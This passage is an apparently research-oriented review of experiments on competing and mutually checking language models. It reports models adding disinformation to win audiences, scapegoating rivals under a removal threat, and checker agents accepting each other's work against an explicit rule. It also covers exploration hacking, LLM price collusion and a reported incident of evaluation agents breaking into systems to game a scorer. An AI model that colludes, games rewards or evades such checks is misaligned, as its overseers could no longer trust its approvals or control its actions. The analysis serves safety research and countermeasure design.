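Braganza (2019), in *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition*, treats this as a general feature of contests. Whoever chooses the winner uses a measure that only stands in for what they want, as citation counts stand in for good science, and competitors then work to score well on it. Braganza represents the measure and the goal as two directions separated by an angle $\theta$, so effort aimed entirely at the measure advances the goal at a rate of $\cos\theta$. At 60 degrees, such effort is half as effective as effort aimed at the goal. At 90 degrees it has no effect on the goal, and beyond that it does harm.

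In Braganza's simulations, the quality of the measure and the competitors' own commitment to the goal determine how much corruption occurs, while the intensity of competition determines how quickly it reaches that level. The model is theoretical and has no data behind it, but it suggests checking, in any experiment on competing language models, whether the contest caused the damage or a flawed measure would have caused it without a contest.

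### Moloch's Bargain

The best-known experiment of this kind is in El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain* (2025). They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source text.

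For each source text:

1. The model writes two messages, each after some private reasoning.
2. Twenty simulated people read both. GPT-4o-mini plays all of them, following short character descriptions, one of which is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.
3. Each one comments on the messages and chooses a favourite.
4. The model trains to imitate the message that the majority preferred, and the program discards the other.

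A second version of the training also teaches the model to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou then had each trained model compete against its untrained version on the test texts, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Task | Model | Win rate, trained on winners (%) | Win rate, trained on winners and comments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.1 | 50.5 |
| Sales | Llama | 56.3 | 55.9 |
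| Elections | Qwen | 52.4 | 53.0 |
| Elections | Llama | 54.2 | 54.9 |
| Social media | Qwen | 55.4 | 57.5 |
| Social media | Llama | 52.8 | 52.4 |

They also asked GPT-4o whether each message had a harmful feature. The table gives the percentage of messages that did, with the relative change in brackets.

| Harm | Model | Untrained | Winners | Winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.9 | 1.4 (+57%) | 1.3 (+40%) |
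| Misrepresentation in sales | Llama | 2.3 | 2.4 (+6%) | 2.6 (+14%) |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.7 | 7.0 (+22%) | 7.2 (+27%) |
| Disinformation in elections | Llama | 5.1 | 6.4 (+26%) | 6.4 (+26%) |
| Populism in elections | Qwen | 26.7 | 30.0 (+12%) | 29.9 (+12%) |
| Populism in elections | Llama | 23.0 | 24.5 (+6%) | 25.0 (+8%) |
| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.7 | 4.0 (+139%) | 4.8 (+189%) |
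| Disinformation on social media | Llama | 7.8 | 6.6 (−15%) | 5.5 (−29%) |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Qwen | 1.6 | 1.7 (+6%) | 1.9 (+16%) |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | Llama | 1.0 | 1.2 (+27%) | 1.4 (+40%) |

Harm rose in 18 of the 20 comparisons, but mostly from a low base. Disinformation rose by 188.6%, the paper's most striking figure, from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The 14% rise in misrepresentation is about three extra pitches in 1,024, less than the variation between repeated runs of GPT-4o's check on the untrained model.

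The abstract also pairs numbers that don't belong together. It sets a 6.3% gain in sales beside the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both come from Llama, but the gain is from training on winners alone, where misrepresentation rose 5.7%, and the 14.0% is from the version with comments. For elections, the 4.9% gain in votes is Llama's, while the rises of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism are Qwen's. Only the social media figures all come from the same run. (The gains are also percentage points above an even split, not growth in sales or votes.)

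Harm did not always increase with winning. In sales, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more than half, but its pitches hardly won more often. On social media, Llama won more often while its disinformation fell.

### What the harm checks measured

The checks are cruder than their names suggest. A message counted as disinformation if it contained any number that wasn't in the source, so a false claim without a number passed and a harmless sum of the source's numbers failed. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the figure in the article was at least 78. A message counted as populist if it used phrases such as "take back" or "fight for the people", which are a matter of style. Human annotators agreed with four of the five checks on 18 of 20 examples each, and with the check for unsafe encouragement on 16 of 20.

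When El and Zou repeated the experiment with a different audience, whose members were described only by age, sex, education level, income and the type of area they lived in, the trained models won by more on average in five of the six comparisons of task and method. The harms were less consistent. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, by 19% and 18% on average, but disinformation in elections didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%. Harm fell in 7 of the 20 comparisons.

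For the sales task, 38 human participants compared Llama's pitches from before and after training. They chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated result. The reported statistical significance is overstated because it treats every choice as independent, although each person made about 24. More importantly, participants saw only the pitches and couldn't check them against the product. El and Zou note that real users might penalize invented details if they could recognize them.

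### Was it the competition?

*Moloch's Bargain* has no control that separates competition from persuasion. Both messages in each training contest come from the same model, so the model does not have to keep up with a rival that is also learning to win. The audience picks the more persuasive of two drafts.

A direct control would have the same simulated people score each message on its own and train the model on its higher-scoring messages. If misrepresentation rose as much, an audience that rewards appealing claims it can't check would be enough to explain the increase. A second control could choose the training messages at random, since fine-tuning a model on its own writing may change its behavior even without selection by the audience. I think the first control would show most of the same harm, because the setup gives the audience no way to reward accuracy. A third control, with a rival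 company's model training at the same time, would directly test whether competition makes the harm worse.

### Models told to fight for survival

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) include a comparison without competition in *The Hunger Game Debate*, but they only prompted their models and did no training. Four leading models of mid-2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4) discussed a question over several rounds. In the competitive version, the researchers told the models that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner and that the loser would be removed from the platform. In some runs, a "fair judge" also gave advice and scored every proposal after each round for qualities such as correctness and clarity.

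Another model rated the proposals for boasting, inflammatory language, attacks on opponents and flattery, and these ratings combine into an over-competition score. Quality is accuracy on the first task, which has definite answers, and the share of claims that web searches supported on the other two.

| Task | Version | Quality | Over-competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult search questions | Ordinary debate | 0.24 | 0.07 |
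| Difficult search questions | Competitive | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Difficult search questions | Competitive, fair judge | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Open research questions | Ordinary debate | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Open research questions | Competitive | 0.10 | 1.15 |
| Open research questions | Competitive, fair judge | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | Ordinary debate | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Persuasive essays | Competitive | 0.26 | 1.18 |
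| Persuasive essays | Competitive, fair judge | 0.36 | 0.71 |

Competition did far more damage on tasks with no answer key. On both open tasks, the fair judge roughly halved the bad behaviour and recovered some of the lost factual accuracy, though neither returned to the level of ordinary debate. On the search questions, the judge also reduced the bad behaviour but cut accuracy from 0.20 to 0.10. Ma and colleagues suggest that its feedback made the models converge too early and discouraged the speculative guesses that hard searches need.

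The prompt adds a rival and a threat together, so either could have caused the change. The comparison also includes no run of ordinary debate with a fair judge, so the improvement may come from feedback that would help any discussion.

The choice of judge also affects how models compete. Flattery increased when the judge favoured particular participants regardless of what they wrote. Over-competition fell when the models themselves voted for the worst proposal, much as it did with the fair judge. But as rounds passed and models dropped out, the models scapegoated more in their votes, criticizing opponents to save themselves. Riedl and colleagues found the same behaviour among skilled designers, and it makes contestants' votes a risky source of reward for training.

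Training can only reinforce what a model already does at least occasionally, so a model's prompted behaviour is where training starts. These models boasted and attacked each other when a prompt raised the stakes. In DeepMind's debate runs, where the verdict set the reward, the critic grew more aggressive during training.

### Where each design leaves an opening

The table lists the main designs and the two incentives.

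| Design | Can a model gain by making its rival do worse? | Can it gain by misleading whoever scores the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Two models attempt a problem separately | It may earn more if the rival fails, but has no way to cause it | Not with a sound verifier |
| Agon's drafter | No, only its own answer counts | Not with a sound verifier |
| Agon's challenger, with the conversion bonus | It earns more after a failed draft, but can't change the draft | Not with a sound verifier |
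| Drafter rewarded with $c(a) - c(b)$ | Yes, by $q - q'$ | Not with a sound verifier, but it can mislead its reader |
| Team reward | No, a partner's failure can only lower its reward | Depends on the scorer |
| Proposer and solver | Yes, including with invalid or ambiguous tasks | Yes, if a model writes the answer key or checks the task |
| Game with fixed rules | Yes, but only through legal moves | No, a program decides |
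| Solver and critic before a judge | The critic can lower the solver's reward, but can't change its answer | Yes, both can |
| Attacker and defender | Yes, by design, and a zero-sum reward also counts nonsense replies | Yes, if the classifier or judge makes mistakes |
| Messages competing for an audience | No, if the model writes them separately | Yes, when the audience can't check the claims |
| Models that rate or vote on each other | Yes, by marking rivals down | Yes, by exaggerating their own work |

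## Collusion between models meant to compete or to check each other

Collusion benefits both models at the expense of whoever relies on the contest, whereas sabotage benefits one model at the other's expense. For example, a critic could approve everything a solver writes, or two reviewers could pass each other's work without reading it. The incentive to collude depends mostly on whether the models' combined reward can increase.

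### Why a strict contest leaves nothing to agree on

Suppose models A and B play one round of a game in which their rewards always add up to $k$. At equilibrium, A earns $v$ on average and B earns $k - v$. Any plan the two could make together gives A some average reward $a$ and leaves $k - a$ for B. A prefers the plan to the equilibrium only if $a > v$, and B prefers it only if

$$k - a > k - v, \quad\text{that is,}\quad a < v$$

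No plan satisfies both conditions.

Repeating the game doesn't change this by itself, because ten rounds have a total of $10k$ and the same argument applies to that total. Letting the models exchange messages doesn't help them either, since any offer that is good for one is bad for the other.

The argument holds only if there are exactly two players, their rewards have a fixed total, and each player cares only about its reward. Real training setups often break at least one of these conditions.

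### What gives two rivals a reason to collude

Competing models can have a reason to collude when the designer adds a bonus or penalty to the contest's own reward. Suppose a debate gives the winner 1 and the loser −1, so that two evenly matched debaters average 0. If the designer also gives each debater 0.5 whenever both answers look sound to the judge, both do better by not pointing out each other's mistakes. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes this bargain as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". Penalizing both debaters for an inconclusive debate could have the same effect.

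In *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei considered rewarding both debaters when both act honestly. They rejected the idea because they had no prior definition of honesty to base the reward on, so both debaters could earn the reward by telling lies that sound consistent.

Agon's conversion bonus also makes the total reward vary, but two models wouldn't gain by trading failures, because the bonus (1) is smaller than the reward for a right answer (2). Suppose each drafts once and challenges once, on problems both can solve. If both always answer correctly, each earns 2 + 2 = 4. If each fails on purpose when drafting, so that the other collects the bonus, each earns 0 + 3 = 3. With a bonus of 3, each would earn 5 by trading, and the models would have a reason to take turns failing.

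The loss can also fall on a third party. Two shops that compete on price are rivals, but their combined profit isn't fixed, because the buyers supply it. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had language models set prices in a simulated market, and Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, reused it. The published demand formula gives these profits per period:

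| A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| 1.93 (monopoly) | 1.93 | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| 1.66 (undercutting) | 1.93 | 41.2 | 20.1 |

Both sellers prefer the monopoly price to the competitive one. But in a single period, each would earn more by undercutting the other, so the high price doesn't hold.

Repeated play with memory can make it hold. Suppose each seller charges the monopoly price until the other undercuts, then charges the competitive price forever. If a seller values each period's profit at $\delta$ times the previous period's, keeping the high price is at least as good as undercutting when

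$$\frac{33.8}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 41.2 + \frac{22.3\,\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \delta \ge \frac{41.2 - 33.8}{41.2 - 22.3} \approx 0.39$$

Sellers that care even moderately about the future can therefore keep prices high without communicating. Messages can make it easier to settle on a plan, but the payoffs make the plan profitable.

When one set of weights plays both sides of a constant-sum game, the two copies' combined reward is the same whatever they do. If the training program credited the model with that combined reward, it would have no incentive to play honestly or avoid collusion. Self-play avoids this by crediting each role with its own result. This makes the copies rivals only over reward, and they still share whatever else training has taught them. If a model had acquired the goal of getting certain flawed answers accepted, both copies would have that goal and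 could pursue it without communicating.

### Testing the debate payoffs

In DeepMind's debate training, the solver earns $r$, its share of the judge's votes, and the critic earns $1-r$. The two can't both gain by colluding in the contest itself, because every vote the critic gives up goes to the solver.

Two smaller rewards fall outside it. Kenton and colleagues subtract points in proportion to how far a critique or rebuttal exceeds its word limit, and a badly formatted response gets −1 instead of its whole reward. Each penalty depends only on the player's own text, so neither player can give points to the other. The penalties still allow a truce in the version with a rebuttal. Suppose both sides write over the limit, each losing 0.1, and the extra persuasion cancels out. If both stopped, $r$ would stay the same and each would gain 0.1. This truce would not harm the judge and might even help.

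The debate setup mostly rules out other ways to collude. Each debate covers one problem, so the players have no past favours to return. The judge sees everything one player shows the other. A wrong verdict only moves reward between the players, although a user who receives a wrong answer is worse off.

The remaining possible route to collusion is through the weights that the solver and critic share. The training record shows no sign of this, since the critic's concessions became rare, as one would expect if the two were competing. This is evidence about a model that mostly follows its reward, but it provides little evidence about a model with its own goals.

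A model could also avoid learning to win by not trying strategies that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) proposes testing for it by freezing one debater and continuing to train its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it probably wasn't leaving weaknesses open. But the test depends on the opponent trying to win, and an opponent descended from the same model might also hold back.

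Irving, Christiano and Amodei also considered a debater capable enough to break into the system's code and change the rewards so that both sides win forever. Choosing different payoffs would not prevent this, because the debater could change those too. Its opponent could win by exposing the attempt, but the researchers were uneasy about relying on that.

### Two agents that check each other's work

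The clearest measurements of collusion come from a game in which the agents aren't rivals. Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) designed it in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, and Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, used it to train a model against collusion. Two agents play ten episodes and remember all of them. In each episode:

1. Each agent solves its own task with tools, such as checking a program for bugs. The tools leave a log, typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long.
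2. The agents exchange short messages, about 1,000 characters in total from each side.
3. Each accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows acceptance only after reading the complete log.
4. Both agents receive 10 points for each of the two verdicts that matches whether the work was actually correct.
5. Each writes a private note for later episodes.

The log never fits, so the rule requires both agents to reject every time. But a rejection earns points only when the work is wrong. The agents' work is right about 87% of the time, which gives these rewards for one verdict:

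| Peer's work | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Right (87%) | 10 | 0 |
| Wrong (13%) | 0 | 10 |
| Average | 8.7 | 1.3 |

Each agent also collects the points for its partner's verdict. Two agents that always accept therefore average 17.4 points each per episode, while two that follow the rule average 2.6.

Shi and colleagues tested ten models, and in 93.6% of the runs the two agents began to accept each other's work without the log, though never in the first episode. On ten of the task sequences, the share of episodes in which both accepted ranged from 14% for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. More capable agents should have a stronger incentive to collude, since their work is more often right, and the results roughly fit this. The five models that solved at least 88% of their own tasks colluded in 68% to 83% of episodes. The other five averaged about 49%, although they included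 Gemini 3.7 Flash, which had the highest rate of all.

An agent that follows the rule usually learns afterwards that its verdict was wrong. Of 100 agents running on Qwen3.6-27B, 98 wrote a private note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without the log. Agents that were still rejecting accepted on their next verdict 64% of the time after such a note and 11% of the time after any other note.

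"Collusion" is a loose name for this, because accepting earns more reward whatever the partner does, and each agent could learn the habit without any agreement. The agents did break an explicit instruction, since their prompt told them to maximize reward while complying with the rule. If both agents accept everything, their approvals carry no information, and accepted work is right 87% of the time, the same as unchecked work. This failure comes from shared rewards, as it does when agreement rewards reinforce a shared wrong answer, and it doesn't show that rivals would do the same.

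Luo and colleagues compare the game with an incident in July 2026. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation from one another, but they found a way to communicate and together broke into Hugging Face's systems. The evaluation group METR concluded that they were trying to make the evaluation's scorer pass tasks that couldn't be solved. These agents weren't competing with each other either, and the scorer was an obstacle to all of them.

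### Why a penalty for bad approvals must be so large

The natural remedy is to punish an agent for accepting work that turns out to be wrong. Luo and colleagues worked out how large the punishment must be. Let $p$ be the chance that the peer's work is right. Accepting earns +1 if it is right and $-(1+\lambda)$ if it is wrong, while rejecting earns −1 and +1. Without the log, accepting is still the better choice when

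$$p - (1-p)(1+\lambda) > (1-p) - p, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \lambda < \frac{4p-2}{1-p}$$

The penalty $\lambda$ must exceed about 11.4 at $p = 0.87$, 36 at $p = 0.95$, and 196 at $p = 0.99$. It has to grow as the agents become more reliable, and a huge penalty for a rare event makes training noisy.

*PROVE* bases the reward on the evidence behind a verdict instead of on the result alone:

| | Accept | Reject |
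|---|---|---|
| Complete log arrived, verdict right | +1 | +1 |
| Complete log arrived, verdict wrong | −1 | −1 |
| Complete log didn't arrive | −1 | 0 |

A program compares text to decide whether the log arrived, so no judge is involved. Without the log, rejecting is better for every value of $p$. With the log, a correct verdict earns more than refusing to check, so an agent can't do best by rejecting everything.

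The method also gives each message, note and verdict its own reward. For example, a note gets the reward of the agent's next verdict, because it influences that verdict. The steps in which an agent solves its own task get +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong.

Luo and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen3.6-27B with GRPO on 192 interactions of six episodes each. Then they tested it over ten episodes on task sequences it hadn't seen:

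| Share (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both agents accept without the log | 65.0 | 1.0 |
| Single verdicts that accept without the log | 72.5 | 5.5 |
| Agents' own tasks solved | 87.0 | 86.5 |

The trained agents were still told when their rejections were wrong, and this happened more often because they rejected more. They wrote a note relaxing the rule after 32% of these messages, down from 78% before training, and acted on such notes 9% of the time, down from 72%. The behaviour still held when a trained agent worked with an untrained partner. The trained agent accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, while its partner accepted as often as before.

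The training fixes a narrower problem than the headline suggests. When the log couldn't get through, the trained agents rejected nearly everything, which obeyed the rule but left mostly correct work unapproved. When the log could get through, agents were counted as accepting without it in 33% of verdicts after training, down from 47.5%, though many of those acceptances followed a complete or nearly complete log that the strict text comparison didn't recognize. The evidence comes from one training run of one model in one environment, with ten test sequences. Rewarding only the checking lowered the agents' success at their own tasks.

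### Rivals that form alliances

Models that are real rivals also collude, at least when a game has more than two players. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, used two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players bluff about their cards and challenge each other's claims. In Cleanup, players collect apples from an orchard that stops producing unless someone cleans the river. Even if the four players' rewards had a fixed total, two players could gain at the expense of the other two.

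The researchers offered an agent a private channel to one other player, or a strategic hint that only the pair would see. They described the offer as secret and unfair to the other players. The agent could decline without penalty, and the partner it chose had to accept as well. Ten of the twelve models accepted both offers at least 98% of the time. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B refused.

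Those refusals depended on the wording. When a neutral description left out the unfairness, Claude accepted the channel every time and the hint 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hint 90% of the time. Stating the ethical concerns explicitly cut acceptance to between 0% and 16% in the eight larger models. A model's answer when asked whether it would join an unfair scheme is therefore weak evidence of what it will do if nobody calls the scheme unfair.

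Four small open models then played the games with the tools. When the allies had the private channel in Liar's Bar, their rate of challenging fell from 98% to 31%, and their average score rose from 10 to 32 points per game. Nearly three-quarters of their messages contained a promise not to challenge each other. In Cleanup, the outsiders' scores largely stopped growing.

The results with the channel are more informative than those with the hint, because the Liar's Bar hint told the allies to spare each other. Neither set of results shows that competitive training would produce alliances, because the researchers supplied the tools and the models acted on prompts without learning from the outcome.

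### Sellers that keep prices high

Price-setting agents come closer to spontaneous collusion, because nobody offers them a scheme and they can't talk to each other. As Garra recounts, Fish and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 periods. Prices settled above the competitive level both when the prompt warned against undermining profitability and when it reminded the agent that lower prices sell more, but they were higher with the warning. When the researchers restarted a run from an earlier point and added a worry about price wars to an agent's notes, its prices rose, so the written reasoning seems to affect the price.

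In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the sellers, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They prompted patient agents to maximize profit over a long horizon and myopic agents to maximize it over a short one.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two myopic agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
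| One sees more of the rival's past prices than the other | 7% |
| Patient agent and a simple Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Patient agents on a 32B and a 14B model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

These results mostly match the theory. Patience matters because the threat of a price war works only on a seller that cares about later profits, and data matters because a seller can't punish undercutting that it doesn't see. Using models of different sizes made almost no difference, because the larger model set a price and the smaller one followed. Adding a third seller raised prices, and they fell only with four or five sellers.

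The market in that study gives every seller some customers even at a high price. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) used a harsher market, in which the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Most standard learning programs end up setting prices near cost there. Language-model agents that set a new price every period, after seeing the full history of both sellers' prices, kept prices high. Agents that saw a summary of their own profits and only occasionally updated a range of prices moved towards the competitive level when they played copies of themselves. The two setups differ in several ways at once, so the study doesn't show which difference matters.

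Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning, and high prices alone don't prove an understanding between sellers. One standard program, which tries prices whose results are still uncertain, also kept prices near the maximum when it played against a copy of itself.

### Which countermeasures hold up

Constant-sum rewards are the only remedy that removes the reason to collude. They work only with two players and a fixed total, so they can't prevent collusion in a four-player game or a market with buyers. They also bring back the problems of strict contests, in which a critic bluffs and a drafter may gain by misleading its reader. Any separate reward for good conduct should depend only on what each model does on its own, since rewarding joint good conduct gives the two models a shared reward they could collude to get.

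Removing the incentive later may not be enough. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, saved 45 runs of the checking game at the point where the two agents had accepted each other's work twice, then resumed each run with one thing changed. The figures are the percentage of later episodes in which both agents accepted without the log:

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
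|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| Reward stops, and the agents know it | 56 | 100 | 97 |
| 10-point penalty for each such acceptance, unexplained | 66 | 100 | 98 |
| Same penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19 | 82 | 86 |
| Reward stops, past messages deleted | 0 | 100 | 45 |
| Reward stops, both memories wiped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a 10-point penalty, accepting without the log earns at most 0 and rejecting earns at least 0, no matter how often the work is right, so the penalty should have stopped the agents from accepting without it. They mostly kept doing so, perhaps because they saw the penalty only as a lower total, and for only four episodes.

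Garra found that a penalty worked much better when it applied from the start. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, prices averaged 0.57 when the sellers' prompt warned them against undermining profitability. A notice that someone was monitoring the market lowered this to 0.24, and a hidden penalty that grew with past overcharging lowered it to 0.08. These figures are rough because each condition had only seven runs. Adding a third seller with random prices pushed prices below the competitive level, but part of that effect is ordinary competition.

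In Cahyono's results, wiping the agents' memory worked best against collusion, ending it in every run, while deleting one part of the memory usually didn't. But a wiped agent also loses what it learned about the task, and collusion can return. While the reward continued, pairs with no memory began to collude again within five episodes in 2 of 15 runs for GPT-6-Luna, 4 of 15 for Gemini and all 15 for DeepSeek. Memory matters less in most competitive training, because models keep no record from one problem to the next.

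Pairing different models does not reliably prevent collusion. With the reward still in place, Cahyono replaced one colluding agent with a new one based on another company's model, and collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. The new agent always rejected at first, then learned that accepting was rewarded. Collusion seems to depend on whether one partner refuses. In Zeng and Rudzicz's study, GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of the hint, but only 3% of the offers led to an alliance, mostly because it chose Claude as its partner and Claude declined. In *PROVE*, training one agent of the pair reduced the share of episodes in which both accepted from 65% to 8.5%.

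Tying the reward to evidence and making that evidence available have the best results in the checking game. Cahyono told colluding agents that complete logs could now get through and planted faulty work. The agents accepted the faulty work in 2 of 135 cases, about as rarely as agents with no memory. They stopped breaking the rule once it was possible to follow. This works only where a program outside the agents' control can confirm that the evidence arrived. It can work for a reviewer that must see the tests pass before approving code, but not for a reviewer of an essay or a research plan, because someone has to judge whether the evidence is good enough.
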